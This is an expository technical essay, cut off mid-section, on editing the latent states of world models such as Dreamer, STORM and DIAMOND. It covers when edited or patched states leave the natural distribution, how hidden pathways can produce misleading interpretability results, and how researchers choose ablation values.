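# Whether edited world-model latents stay on-distribution and stay meaningful

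## World models, their latent states, and how they are edited

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment changes in response to actions. Researchers train one on recordings, such as video of an Atari game and the player's joystick moves, then use it as a simulator in which an agent can practise or plan without the real game. Many world models compress their inputs so far into a latent state, an internal vector or set of codes that represents the model's estimate of the environment's current state, and predict the next latent state from the present one. The numbers in a latent state have no labels. To find out what they encode, and why an agent acts as it does, researchers edit the state, or intervene on it, by changing some of the numbers while the model runs and observing what happens next.

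In the game Breakout, a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. If the ball is falling on the right and the agent is about to move the paddle right, a researcher could edit the latent state to encode a ball falling on the left, leave everything else unchanged, and test whether the agent would now go left. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, carried out the first half of this experiment on IRIS, a transformer world model. A linear probe (a regression that estimates a quantity from a network's internal activations) explained about 85% of the variance in the ball's horizontal position. Zhang then shifted the activations along the direction the probe had found, and larger shifts changed IRIS's predictions more, with a correlation of 0.97. This is decent evidence that IRIS uses this direction, but it doesn't show that the predicted ball went left, because Zhang measured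 only how much the predictions changed. Zhang also did not test an agent's choices.

Even if the agent does go left, the move may reveal little about how it normally uses the ball's position, because the edited state came from arithmetic rather than from the game. When the ball really is on the left, the latent state also holds a speed, a paddle position and a recent past that fit with that position. The edited state may combine things that never occur together, and the agent could be reacting to a malformed input. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a 2026 paper on edits to neural networks in general, points out that researchers treat the results of such edits as evidence about a model's natural mechanism, which assumes that the edited state is one the model could plausibly be in.

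### The parts of a world model

World models differ a good deal in design but share a few parts. Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026) describe these parts in *One Lens, Many Worlds* in order to build one software library for inspecting all the designs. An encoder turns an observation, such as a video frame, into a latent code. The dynamics, which they call the "transition", compute the next latent state from the present one and the agent's action. A decoder, if the model has one, turns a latent state back into a picture. Other optional outputs predict the reward, choose an action, or estimate how much reward lies ahead.

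While observations keep arriving, the encoder updates the latent state at every step. Without them, the dynamics model predicts each state from only its own last output, and the resulting sequence of predictions is called a rollout. (Challagundla and colleagues call this "imagination" and use "rollout" for a run that includes observations.) A rollout is the natural place to test an edit because no new image can overwrite it.

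### The recurrent state-space model

Much of the work on editing uses Dreamer, a family of agents that learn their behaviour inside a world model. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first version, and *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced the third, DreamerV3. The first three versions all use a recurrent state-space model, which splits the latent state into a deterministic part, $h_t$, that works as a memory, and a randomly sampled part, $z_t$, that holds what the model infers about the present.

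Each time step begins with the memory. A recurrent network combines the previous memory, the previous sample and the previous action:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

What happens next depends on whether an observation $x_t$ is available. If it is, the encoder uses both the memory and the observation to produce a distribution over $z_t$, and the model samples from it:

$$z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$$

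This distribution is the posterior, the model's estimate after the evidence has come in. If there is no observation, a second network has to guess from the memory alone:

$$\hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$$

This is the prior. A rollout alternates between the first equation and the third. At each step, the decoder can turn the pair $(h_t, z_t)$ into a picture, and the agent's policy network, called the actor, takes the same pair as input and outputs an action. Editing the latent state of a Dreamer agent can therefore directly change the agent's action, without decoding a picture first.

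Rollouts work because training pushes the prior towards the posterior. DreamerV3 does this with a loss term that penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, ignoring values below 1 nat. A second term, with a tenth of the weight, pushes the posterior towards the prior. In one demonstration, Hafner and colleagues gave the model five frames of a maze and then only the actions, and it predicted the next 45 frames quite accurately. But the model learns from replayed sequences of real experience. None of the loss terms specifies what $f$ should do with an $h_t$ that a researcher has set by hand, so its behaviour there is a by-product of training on other states.

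In the first Dreamer, $z_t$ consisted of continuous Gaussian variables. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced DreamerV2, replaced them with a vector of categorical codes, each of which picks one option from a fixed list, and DreamerV3 kept the codes. An edit can change a continuous variable slightly, but it can only switch a categorical code from one option to another, because the model never samples a blend such as 60% of one option and 40% of another.

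The effect of an edit also depends on which half of the state it changes. If the researcher changes only $z_t$, the current picture and action may change, but the model draws a new $z$ at the next step, so the edit survives only to the extent that $f$ writes it into $h_{t+1}$. An edit to $h_t$ changes the memory directly, but if observations are still arriving, the encoder combines the edited memory with a true image that shows the ball in its actual position. Even in a rollout, without new observations, the dynamics can pull the state back towards familiar states and undo some or all of the edit, which is known as snap-back.

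Both kinds of edit exist in practice. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how long edits last, left DreamerV3's $h_t$ alone and replaced the scores from which the prior draws $z_t$, an array of 32 codes with 16 options each. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (Benfeghoul, Guo and colleagues, 2024) instead adjusted $h_t$ by gradient descent just before DreamerV3 acted, recomputed $z_t$ from the adjusted $h_t$ and the real image, and let the actor choose an action from the new pair. The aim was to help the agent, not to explain it, and both its reconstructions and its task scores improved in 3D navigation. The method also penalized moving $z_t$ too far from its original estimate, since otherwise nothing would have kept the adjusted state faithful to what the agent was seeing.

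### Transformers, diffusion models and joint-embedding models

*STORM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the recurrent network with a transformer. Its encoder turns each frame into 32 codes with 32 options each. Unlike Dreamer's encoder, it uses only that frame, so $z_t \sim q(z_t \mid o_t)$, where $o_t$ is the frame. The model then combines the codes and the action into a single token. The transformer processes all the tokens so far, outputs a vector $h_t$, and predicts the next codes from it. During a rollout it caches intermediate results for the earlier tokens, so the state consists of the latest codes plus that cache. If a researcher edits only the latest codes to move a ball from right to left, the cached history still has the ball on the right. Zhang and colleagues credit this history with making the speed and direction of moving objects easy to infer, which suggests that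 the edit changes the ball's apparent speed as well as its position. STORM's decoder takes only $z_t$ as input, so an edit to the history doesn't change the current picture, even though it can change the next one.

Dreamer has moved the same way. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which compresses video frames into continuous representations and predicts them with a transformer, so the equations above don't describe it. *CausalDreamer* (2026) builds on a 350-million-parameter model of this type, which represents each frame with 32 spatial tokens, an action token and a few auxiliary tokens. Each token can draw on others in the same frame and in earlier frames. No single vector represents the current state, and a ball may occupy several tokens in each of several frames, so anyone editing it has to choose which tokens to change.

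Diffusion models generate an image by starting from noise and removing it in steps. DIAMOND, introduced in *Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024), generates each new game frame this way from a buffer of recent frames and actions. The new frame then replaces the oldest one in the buffer, and the process repeats. DIAMOND carries the frames themselves from step to step, rather than a compact latent state. An edit can change the pixels in the buffer or the activations inside the denoising network while it generates a frame. Yao and colleagues edited the activations at all three denoising steps of one frame. The network computes its activations afresh for the next frame, so editing them affects later frames only if it changes the generated image. Such an edit can also affect the agent only through the image, because the agent is a separate network that takes images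 as input.

Joint-embedding models predict embeddings and never generate images. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder to turn each frame into an embedding, $z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t)$, and a predictor to estimate the next embedding, $\hat{z}_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t)$, from a short history of embeddings. Prediction alone has a trivial solution, mapping every frame to the same vector. A second loss term prevents this by pushing the embeddings towards a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. To choose actions, the system simulates many action sequences and favours those whose final embedding is closest to the embedding of a goal image. The state is therefore the recent embeddings, and editing them changes the distance to the goal and perhaps the plan. Because the model has no decoder, researchers can't view the edited scene and have to check it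 with a probe or by comparing the edited embeddings with those of real frames.

### Kinds of edit

The simplest edit adds a direction to the state. Zhang used $h' = h + \alpha \hat{w}$, where $\hat{w}$ is the probe's direction and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. Another way to get a direction is to take the difference between the average state with the ball on the left and the average state with it on the right. Either way, the researcher has to choose $\alpha$, and the formula doesn't show when it is too large.

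Patching takes the new value from another run. The run that supplies the value is the donor and the run that receives it is the recipient. In the Breakout case the donor would be a moment with the ball on the left. Challagundla and colleagues score a patch by how far it moves some measured output $m$, such as the probability of going left, from the recipient's value to the donor's:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{recipient}}}{m_{\text{donor}} - m_{\text{recipient}}}$$

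A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means the recipient now behaves like the donor. Their library clips scores to this range, so a patched run that overshoots the donor gets the same score as one that matches it exactly. This hides useful information, because an overshoot suggests that something unusual is happening. The patched value is natural, since the model computed it in the donor run, but its combination with the rest of the recipient's state may be new.

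Patching a whole vector carries over everything in it, so a third method swaps only a learned subspace, a few directions out of the full set. If the rows of a matrix $R$ are those directions, as unit vectors at right angles to each other, the edit is $h' = h + R^{\top}(R h_{\text{donor}} - R h)$. The part of the state inside the subspace comes from the donor and the rest stays as it was. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, used a variant that needs no donor when the edit is made. Their world model has a recurrent state of 192 numbers and simulates two discs that move and collide in a box. For each training example, they changed one disc's velocity in the observation and took the latent state that the model formed from this changed input, called the native counterfactual state. They subtracted the original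 state from it, found the main directions among many such differences, and fitted a simple formula that predicts how far to move along each one.

Four directions were enough to edit velocity. After a single edit, with no further correction, the model followed the intended new path for 12 steps closely enough to pass the tests. Position edits failed the specificity controls that the velocity edits had passed. The model is small and received numbers instead of images, so the position result may not carry over to Atari, but it is a reason for caution about the ball example, which sounds easy but is a position edit.

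A fourth method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a state $x$ as a long list of features $f$, most of them zero, and rebuilds $x$ from the few that are active. Researchers hope that each feature matches a single thing, such as "ball near the left wall". To clamp feature $j$, the researcher replaces its value $f_j$ with a chosen number $c$ and adds the difference back to the state: $x' = x + (c - f_j)\,d_j$, where $d_j$ is feature $j$'s direction. Clamping a chosen feature therefore amounts to adding a direction, by an amount that depends on how active the feature already was.

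Researchers also edit states to remove information, replacing part of a state with its average over a dataset (mean ablation) or its value on another sampled input (resample ablation).

### On-distribution and meaningful

The natural distribution is the distribution of latent states that the unedited model produces on ordinary games. These states don't fill the space available to them, because the numbers in them vary together. They are like points on a curved sheet of paper hanging in a room. Every point in the room is a possible setting of the numbers, but natural states lie only on the sheet, which is called the manifold, or very close to it. Moving along the sheet in one direction corresponds to the ball going sideways, and in the other to the ball going up or down. Adding a vector to a point on the sheet usually gives a point off the sheet. The midpoint between two points on either side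 of the bend is also off the sheet, even though both points came from real games.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines divergence formally. Let $\mathcal{S}_K$ be the set of states that the model can produce on inputs of class $K$, say "ball on the left". An edited state that is supposed to belong to class $K$ is divergent if it lies outside $\mathcal{S}_K$. By this definition, an edited state can be divergent even if the model could produce it on inputs of another class. This can happen when an edit meant to move the ball to the left is too weak and the state still encodes a ball on the right.

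Whether the model can produce a state is too weak a test for some models. DreamerV3 mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into each code's distribution, so every combination of codes has a nonzero probability. With 32 codes of 16 options each, however, the least likely combinations have a probability below $10^{-100}$, which is too improbable to count as natural. A more useful test is how far an edited state lies from the states that normally occur, or how improbable it is.

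An edited state can be on-distribution without being meaningful. An edit that moves the ball is meaningful if the new state represents the ball in its new place with everything else unchanged, and if the model then computes its predictions and actions as it normally would for such a ball. Copying the entire latent state from a donor game into the recipient gives a state that is as natural as possible, but it changes the paddle, the bricks and the score as well as the ball, so if the agent then goes left, we can't tell which of these changes caused it.

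An edit meant to move the ball can also fail because the model doesn't represent a ball. Yao and colleagues planned to include Breakout in their study but dropped it after running a ball detector on unedited rollouts. The detector found the ball in 86% of DIAMOND's frames, 5% of STORM's (from an interrupted training run), and none of DreamerV3's 1,992 frames. The result may partly reflect the detector and these particular training runs, and the latent state could in principle still encode a ball that doesn't appear in the picture. But a researcher who edited "the ball" in that DreamerV3 model would have had little reason to think the edit changed a representation of a ball.

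Leaving the manifold doesn't always destroy an edit's meaning, either. The divergence is harmless if the state has moved in a direction that the rest of the network ignores. It is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural states of the relevant kind but affects behaviour after the edit. The agent then goes left, as the researcher expected, but for a reason that never operates in a real game. The agent's behaviour looks the same in both cases. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* notes that in a real network, nobody knows in advance which successful edits worked for the right reason.

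## Deciding when an off-distribution state spoils a conclusion

An edited latent state is rarely an exact copy of a natural one, so researchers have to decide how much divergence a conclusion can tolerate. That depends on the conclusion, so it is worth writing the claim down before making the edit. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on evaluating such experiments, separates two types of claim. One is that a simpler model, such as "find the ball, then move the paddle towards it", describes how a network works. The other is only that a particular component supports a behaviour. An engineer who just wants to push a Breakout agent to the left doesn't need to establish either claim, since the edit only has to work.

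### What a claim can require

Suppose the claim is that the agent moves left because its latent state represents the ball on the left. An edit that fully supported this claim would meet five requirements:

- Each number in the edited state lies in its usual range. An edit that adds a direction breaks this requirement if the push is too large.
- The numbers can occur together. A score of zero and a hole in the wall of bricks both occur in real games, but never at the same moment.
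- The state fits its history. A frame with the ball on the far left is ordinary, but not if the ball was on the far right one frame earlier.
- The state means what the researcher intended. An edit that moves the paddle instead of the ball can produce a perfectly natural state of the wrong situation.
- The model processes the state through its ordinary mechanism, not through a hidden pathway.

An edit can meet some of these and fail others. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) describes an edit that succeeded at first but then failed because it conflicted with the model's history. The model, trained on a simulated world of discs called Rayworld, processes its whole history again at every step. A single edit to a disc's position scored +0.61 in the frame where the researchers made it. One step later the score was −0.63, and the rollout had largely returned to the unedited world.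 The edit persisted when the researchers also rewrote the earlier frames to agree with it.

One of the requirements also implies the other. If the model could have reached exactly the edited state with this history, the rest of the network receives nothing unusual, so it uses its ordinary mechanism. The network may also use that mechanism on a state the model could not have reached, because such a state may differ from reachable ones only in harmless ways.

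A claim that some direction can control the agent requires only evidence of an effect, so none of the five requirements has to be met. A claim about why the agent normally goes left depends on the ordinary mechanism, which is the hardest requirement to check. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, recommends weakening a claim about a feature that fails a check of its natural pathway, even if the feature's label and the effect of editing it both look right.

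### Why swapping numbers produces impossible states

One might hope to avoid trouble by only ever writing in values that the model itself computed. Satchel Grant and colleagues, whose definition of divergence appeared earlier, prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this isn't enough. Their simplest case has two numbers per state. Let the natural states of class $K$ fill a disc with centre $c$ and radius $r$. The donor is $c + u$ and the recipient is $c + v$, where neither $u$ nor $v$ is longer than $r$. The patch takes the first coordinate from the donor and keeps the second from the recipient:

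$$\hat{h} = c + (u_1, v_2), \qquad \|\hat{h} - c\|^2 = u_1^2 + v_2^2$$

The patched state is off the disc whenever $u_1^2 + v_2^2 > r^2$. If the donor is at the disc's rightmost point, $u = (r, 0)$, and the recipient is at its topmost point, $v = (0, r)$, both states are natural, but the patch gives $c + (r, r)$. This is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, about 41% farther than the edge. No swap can land farther out, because neither coordinate can differ from the centre's by more than $r$.

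The proof shows only that some swaps leave the disc. If natural states fill the disc evenly, about 9% of random swaps land outside it, so a researcher who checks a handful of patched states could easily find none outside the disc.

The disc is one case of a general result. Grant and colleagues show that every possible swap between states in a set produces another state in the set only if the set is a Cartesian product, meaning that it contains every combination of the values its coordinates take separately. We can build any such combination by starting from a natural state with the first value and swapping in the others one at a time, each from a natural state that has it. If every swap stays in the set, the final combination is in the set too. Among convex shapes (those that contain the straight line between any two of their points), only boxes with sides parallel to the axes qualify, so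 a tilted box fails.

Swapping coordinates of a latent state is safe only if knowing one coordinate never rules out a value of another. Swapping a learned subspace is the same operation on rotated axes, so every value inside the subspace would need to be able to occur naturally with every value outside it. The positions of the ball and the paddle might meet this condition, but the number of missing bricks and the score can't.

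Grant and colleagues then measured divergence for three common methods in language models. They tested mean-difference patching and sparse autoencoders on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a subspace whose swap produces the behaviour that a hypothesis predicts, they repeated an existing experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters. They compared edited states with natural ones using the Earth Mover's Distance, which is roughly how far the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, the distance was greater than in a baseline that compared natural states with each other.

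In the sparse autoencoder result, rebuilding 2,000 states from their features moved them off the natural distribution, even though no features were changed. The clamping formula given earlier avoids this particular error because it adds only the change in one feature to the original state. A large enough change can still move the state off-distribution, and Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15. They also stress that divergence alone doesn't show that anyone's conclusions are wrong.

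### When divergence is harmless

The clearest harmless case involves the null space of a weight matrix $W$, which is the set of vectors that $W$ turns into zero. If an edit adds such a vector $v$ to a state $h$, then

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

and the next layer receives exactly what it would have received without $v$. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to any later part of the network. If $\psi$ is that part and $X$ is a set of states, the behavioural null space is

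$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{v : \psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \text{ for all } x \in X\}$$

A divergence in this set can't affect the output of $\psi$ on the states in $X$, so it is harmless to claims about that output, but it can still be harmful to claims about what happens inside $\psi$. Even when $\psi$ is a single matrix, the individual products of weights and activations change, and only their sums stay the same.

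Divergence can also be harmless when later layers use only some of the information in a number. Suppose one number in the latent state records how far the ball is to the right of the paddle, and later layers use only its sign. The number also tends to be large when the ball is fast. Swapping in the value from a game with a slow ball may produce a combination of distance and speed that never normally occurs, but if the sign stays the same, so does the agent's action. The unusual combination doesn't undermine the claim that the number's sign controls the agent's direction, though the edit would be a poor way to study how distance and speed vary together.

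So no single list of harmless divergences works for every experiment. Sometimes the researcher even wants to edit the null space, for instance to check that it really is null.

### A hidden pathway in four numbers

To show how a divergence can be pernicious, Grant and colleagues built a network small enough to check by hand. Its state has four numbers, $h_1$ to $h_4$, which feed three units. Each unit is a ReLU, which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero:

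$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The score is $u_1 + u_2 + u_3$, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states, case 1 and case 2. The average class-A state minus the average class-B state is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and mean-difference patching adds this vector to a class-B state to turn it into class A.

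| State | Vector | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited B, case 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edited B, case 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
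| Midpoint of the natural A states | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The patch makes both edited states count as class A, so it succeeds completely by the behavioural measure. But in case 1 the whole score comes from $u_3$, which is inactive on every natural state. The patch there works through a hidden pathway and does not reveal how the network recognises class A.

In case 2 the score comes from $u_1$, which a natural class-A state also uses. But the edit didn't remove all of class B, so the edited state still has $h_4 = 0.5$, while every natural class-A state has $h_4 = 0$. Without that leftover, $u_1$ would be zero and the class wouldn't flip.

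### Do the proposed safeguards work?

One remedy Grant and colleagues discuss is to project the edited state onto the convex hull of the natural class-A states, the smallest convex set that contains them all. Here there are two natural class-A states, so the hull is the line segment between them. Both edited states project to its midpoint, where the score is 0 and the flip disappears. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that divergence, not a natural mechanism, caused the original effect.

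That conclusion is right for case 1, but the projection is weak evidence for it. The same projection also removes the flip in case 2, which went through an ordinary unit. It also happens to land on the only point of the hull that the network doesn't assign to class A. The hull is the segment between two genuine class-A states. Its points have the form $(1 - t,\ t,\ 1,\ 0)$, and their score is positive for every $t$ from 0 to 1 except $t = 0.5$, the midpoint.

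As with the bent sheet earlier, a state can lie between natural states without being natural. Losing an effect after projection also doesn't prove that the effect was spurious. A more direct check, which Grant and colleagues also suggest, is to record which ReLU units are active and look for any that never fire on natural states. This finds $u_3$ but misses the leftover in case 2.

They also give a procedure for classifying a divergence automatically. It finds the natural states of the intended class that are nearest to the edited state, fits a flat surface through them, and projects the edited state onto that surface. The difference between the edited state and its projection is the divergence vector $v$. The procedure then adds $v$ to a range of natural states and classifies the divergence as harmless if the output never changes by more than a set tolerance.

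The procedure gives strange results on the four-number network. In case 1, $v = (0, 0, 0, -0.5)$, and adding it to any of the four natural states leaves the predicted class unchanged, so the procedure classifies the hidden pathway as harmless. In case 2, $v = (0, 0, 0, 0.5)$ turns one natural class-B state into class A, so the procedure classifies the edit that used an ordinary unit as harmful. This happens because the procedure tests $v$ on natural states and not on the state the edit produced. If the researcher uses the score as the output instead of the class, the procedure rejects both edits, provided the tolerance is below 0.25. Grant and colleagues say that their procedure is only approximate, and a "harmless" result is probably best treated as the absence of one kind of warning.

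### Changes that stay dormant

An edit can also look harmless in every test and still change behaviour in a situation nobody tried. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change, meaning that the divergence is in the behavioural null space for some contexts but not all.

They illustrate it by giving the same network three outputs, one per class, and an extra number $v_4$ that represents the context. The network predicts the class with the largest output, and ties go to the class listed first:

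$$y_A = u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3, \qquad y_B = 0.25, \qquad y_C = u_3 + v_4 - 1$$

For the edited state in case 1, $u_3 = 0.5$, so $y_A = 0.25$ and $y_C = v_4 - 0.5$. The prediction is class A, as intended, until $v_4$ exceeds 0.75, when it switches to class C. On natural states, $u_3$ is zero, and with these weights class C can't win until $v_4$ exceeds 1.25. The paper gives the affected range as 0.75 to 1, which is narrower than its numbers imply. If all the test contexts have $v_4$ below 0.75, the experiment won't reveal the switch to class C.

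Testing every context is impossible, so the recommendation is to test several and report any divergence outside the null space. In Breakout, a researcher could repeat the same edit early and late in a game, with the paddle in different places, even if the claim is only about the ball.

### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers argued about hidden pathways before Grant and colleagues named them. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued that patching a subspace can create an "interpretability illusion", in which the edit appears to locate a variable the model uses but actually activates a dormant pathway to the output.

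Their toy network takes a number $x$, computes the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs $0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$, which is just $x$. The third hidden number normally carries $x$ to the output. The first is disconnected, meaning it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is zero for every input. A patch along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the disconnected and dormant numbers together. With a recipient of $x = 1$ and a donor of $x = 5$, the hidden state goes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output becomes 5. This matches the donor's output, even though the patch left the third number unchanged. The patch used the difference between donor and recipient in the disconnected number to change the dormant number, which then changed the output.

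Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small. They used a task in which the model is told that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave something to someone, and should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found that some attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal. The layer-8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads and had seemed to play little part in the task. It expands its input to 3,072 hidden numbers and maps them back to 768, so its output matrix has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions, which leaves a lot of room for disconnected directions.

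They used distributed alignment search to find one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds its output to. They measured how much patching each direction reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. A 100% reduction means the preference has disappeared on average, and a larger reduction means it has reversed.

| Location | Direction found | Same direction without its disconnected part | Whole component |
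|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-8 MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, as expected if the direction carried the signal. In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that provably can't influence the output by itself, and patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right answer. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which is evidence against the idea that the patch relied on something the MLP had learned.

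Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They argued that the effects given that name are simply facts about distributed representations, and that natural states usually do vary along directions that the next layer ignores. They also objected to the test of removing the disconnected part. They applied it to the toy network's third hidden number, which everyone agrees is the right one. Patching along it changes the output from 1 to 5. After the disconnected part is removed, the output reaches only 1.8, or 20% of the effect, so the test seems to reject the correct answer.

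This counterexample is less damaging than it looks. The 20% figure comes from using the remaining piece of the direction at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define patching along a direction of length 1, and if the piece is rescaled to that length, the output is 5 again. But the same is true of the illusory direction, because the toy network has a single output and only one direction in its hidden state affects that output. After rescaling, the test passes every direction that has any component along that one, so the toy network can't show whether the test is good. In GPT-2's MLP, where 768 dimensions can affect the output, the test can at least give different results for different directions.

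Wu and colleagues have a stronger argument about the size of the effect. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, against 74.8% for the residual-stream direction, and they regard the MLP result as a failure to find anything. They add that the percentage reduction can mislead, because a fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50%. The change here would be much larger, though, because GPT-2 favoured the right name by about 33 to 1 on a typical prompt, and a 46.7% reduction would bring this down to roughly 6 to 1. As Makelov and colleagues point out, several components contribute to the signal, so this would be a large share for one of them.

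In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction to make the model swap one fact for another, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower for that of the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues object that Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. A direction fitted this way may only return the donor's answer. This objection to the method seems right to me, but it doesn't affect the GPT-2 Small experiment, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

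Makelov and colleagues themselves raise the strongest alternative reading, which is that the MLP might contain two subspaces that both carry the signal but cancel each other out, so that patching one upsets the balance. Grant and colleagues give an example with the output $h_1 - h_2 + 0.5h_3 + 0.5h_4$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal on natural states. The recipient $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ gives 1 and the donor $(3, 3, -1, -1)$ gives −1. Patching only $h_2$ produces $(1, 3, 1, 1)$, which gives −1 and so matches the donor exactly, even though $h_1$ and $h_2$ always cancel in the output on natural states.

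Makelov and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely to be common, and the result with random weights supports this view. But which reading is right matters little for a claim about the natural mechanism, because in both the patch separates things that normally vary together, and that separation produces the effect. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* treats how often the problem occurs in practice as still in dispute.

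The toy network also shows why distance alone can't settle such cases. Its natural states all have the form $(x, 0, x)$. Patching the correct third number gives $(1, 0, 5)$, which is about 2.8 from the nearest natural state, while the illusory patch gives $(3, 2, 1)$, which is about 2.4 away. The correct patch diverges more, but the divergence is harmless because it affects only an input that is disconnected from the output.

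Considering the size of the effect as well doesn't solve this. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, flags a patched state that is far from the natural ones. It labels the state pernicious if the patch's effect is at least 10% of the original difference in output, and harmless otherwise. By that rule, any successful patch that moves the state far enough is pernicious, including the correct one in the toy network. The rule can help prioritize results for examination, but it can't determine which are false.

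Comparing edits at different locations can rule out general disruption as the explanation for an effect. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) edited the language model Gemma 3 at two neighbouring token positions. The edits caused similar divergence at both, but strongly affected the model's stated confidence at only one. A hidden pathway that exists at only one of the positions could still explain this difference.

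### Decision boundaries in a model with memory

A more relaxed standard is that only decision boundaries matter. If the edited state falls on the same side of every boundary as the natural state it stands for, the network gives the same answer, and under this standard any other difference between the two states is irrelevant. For a network that classifies an input and then stops, this is reasonable for claims about its answers, but not for claims about how it reaches them.

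In a recurrent world model, the dynamics carry an edited state forward, so an edit that doesn't change the agent's current action can still change a later one. Suppose the latent state has two numbers, the ball's position relative to the paddle, $p$, and its velocity, $w$. The agent moves right if $p > 0$ and left otherwise, and the dynamics set the next position to $p + w$. An edit changes the state from $(3, -1)$ to $(3, -4)$. The agent moves right in both cases, so the edit doesn't cross the decision boundary. One step later, the position is 2 in the original run and −1 in the edited run, so the agent moves left in the edited run.

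The change in velocity was in the null space of the policy, but not in the null space of the policy combined with one step of the dynamics. If $\pi$ is the policy and $f^k$ stands for $k$ steps of the dynamics under fixed actions, a divergence $v$ is harmless to the agent's choices over $T$ steps only if

$$\pi(f^k(h + v)) = \pi(f^k(h)) \quad \text{for } k = 0, 1, \dots, T$$

The same applies to the decoder and the reward predictor if the claim involves pictures or rewards. An edited state can decode to exactly the right picture and still contain a difference that becomes visible several frames later. This is a dormant change, as described above, and the rollout itself produces the new contexts.

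This is why Yao and colleagues measure an edit's effect on later predictions as well as on the first one, and why Liu and Chen require a sustained rollout that passes their controls. The dynamics may shrink the difference before any output depends on it. But a check at the moment of the edit can't show whether the difference will fade or grow, so the check has to run for as many steps as the claim covers.

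## Choosing what to write in place of the old latent

To see what the Breakout agent does when the ball is on the left, a researcher needs a replacement value that encodes a ball on the left. To test whether the agent uses the ball's position at all, the researcher needs a value that carries no information about it. There are many such values, and two sensible choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same part of a network.

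Most of the evidence on how to choose a replacement latent comes from language models. The standard methods date from 2024 or earlier, but papers from 2026 still find that results depend on which one researchers use.

### The options in language-model work

Suppose a component of a network, such as an attention head, computes the value $a(x)$ on input $x$. Zero ablation replaces $a(x)$ with zeros. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which examines attention heads in reasoning models, splits the value in two to show what this removes:

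$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the component's average over a reference dataset, and $\delta(x)$ is its deviation from that average on this input. Zero ablation removes both, so it tests what the network can do if the component contributes nothing. But if a head's output is always close to 5, the later layers have never received a 0 from it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as arbitrary, because there's no reason to expect it to be neutral. *Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation anyway, partly because mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It claims only that the heads are necessary in the sense that completely removing them hurts performance. Zero is a more natural value for sparse autoencoder features, most of which are inactive on most inputs.

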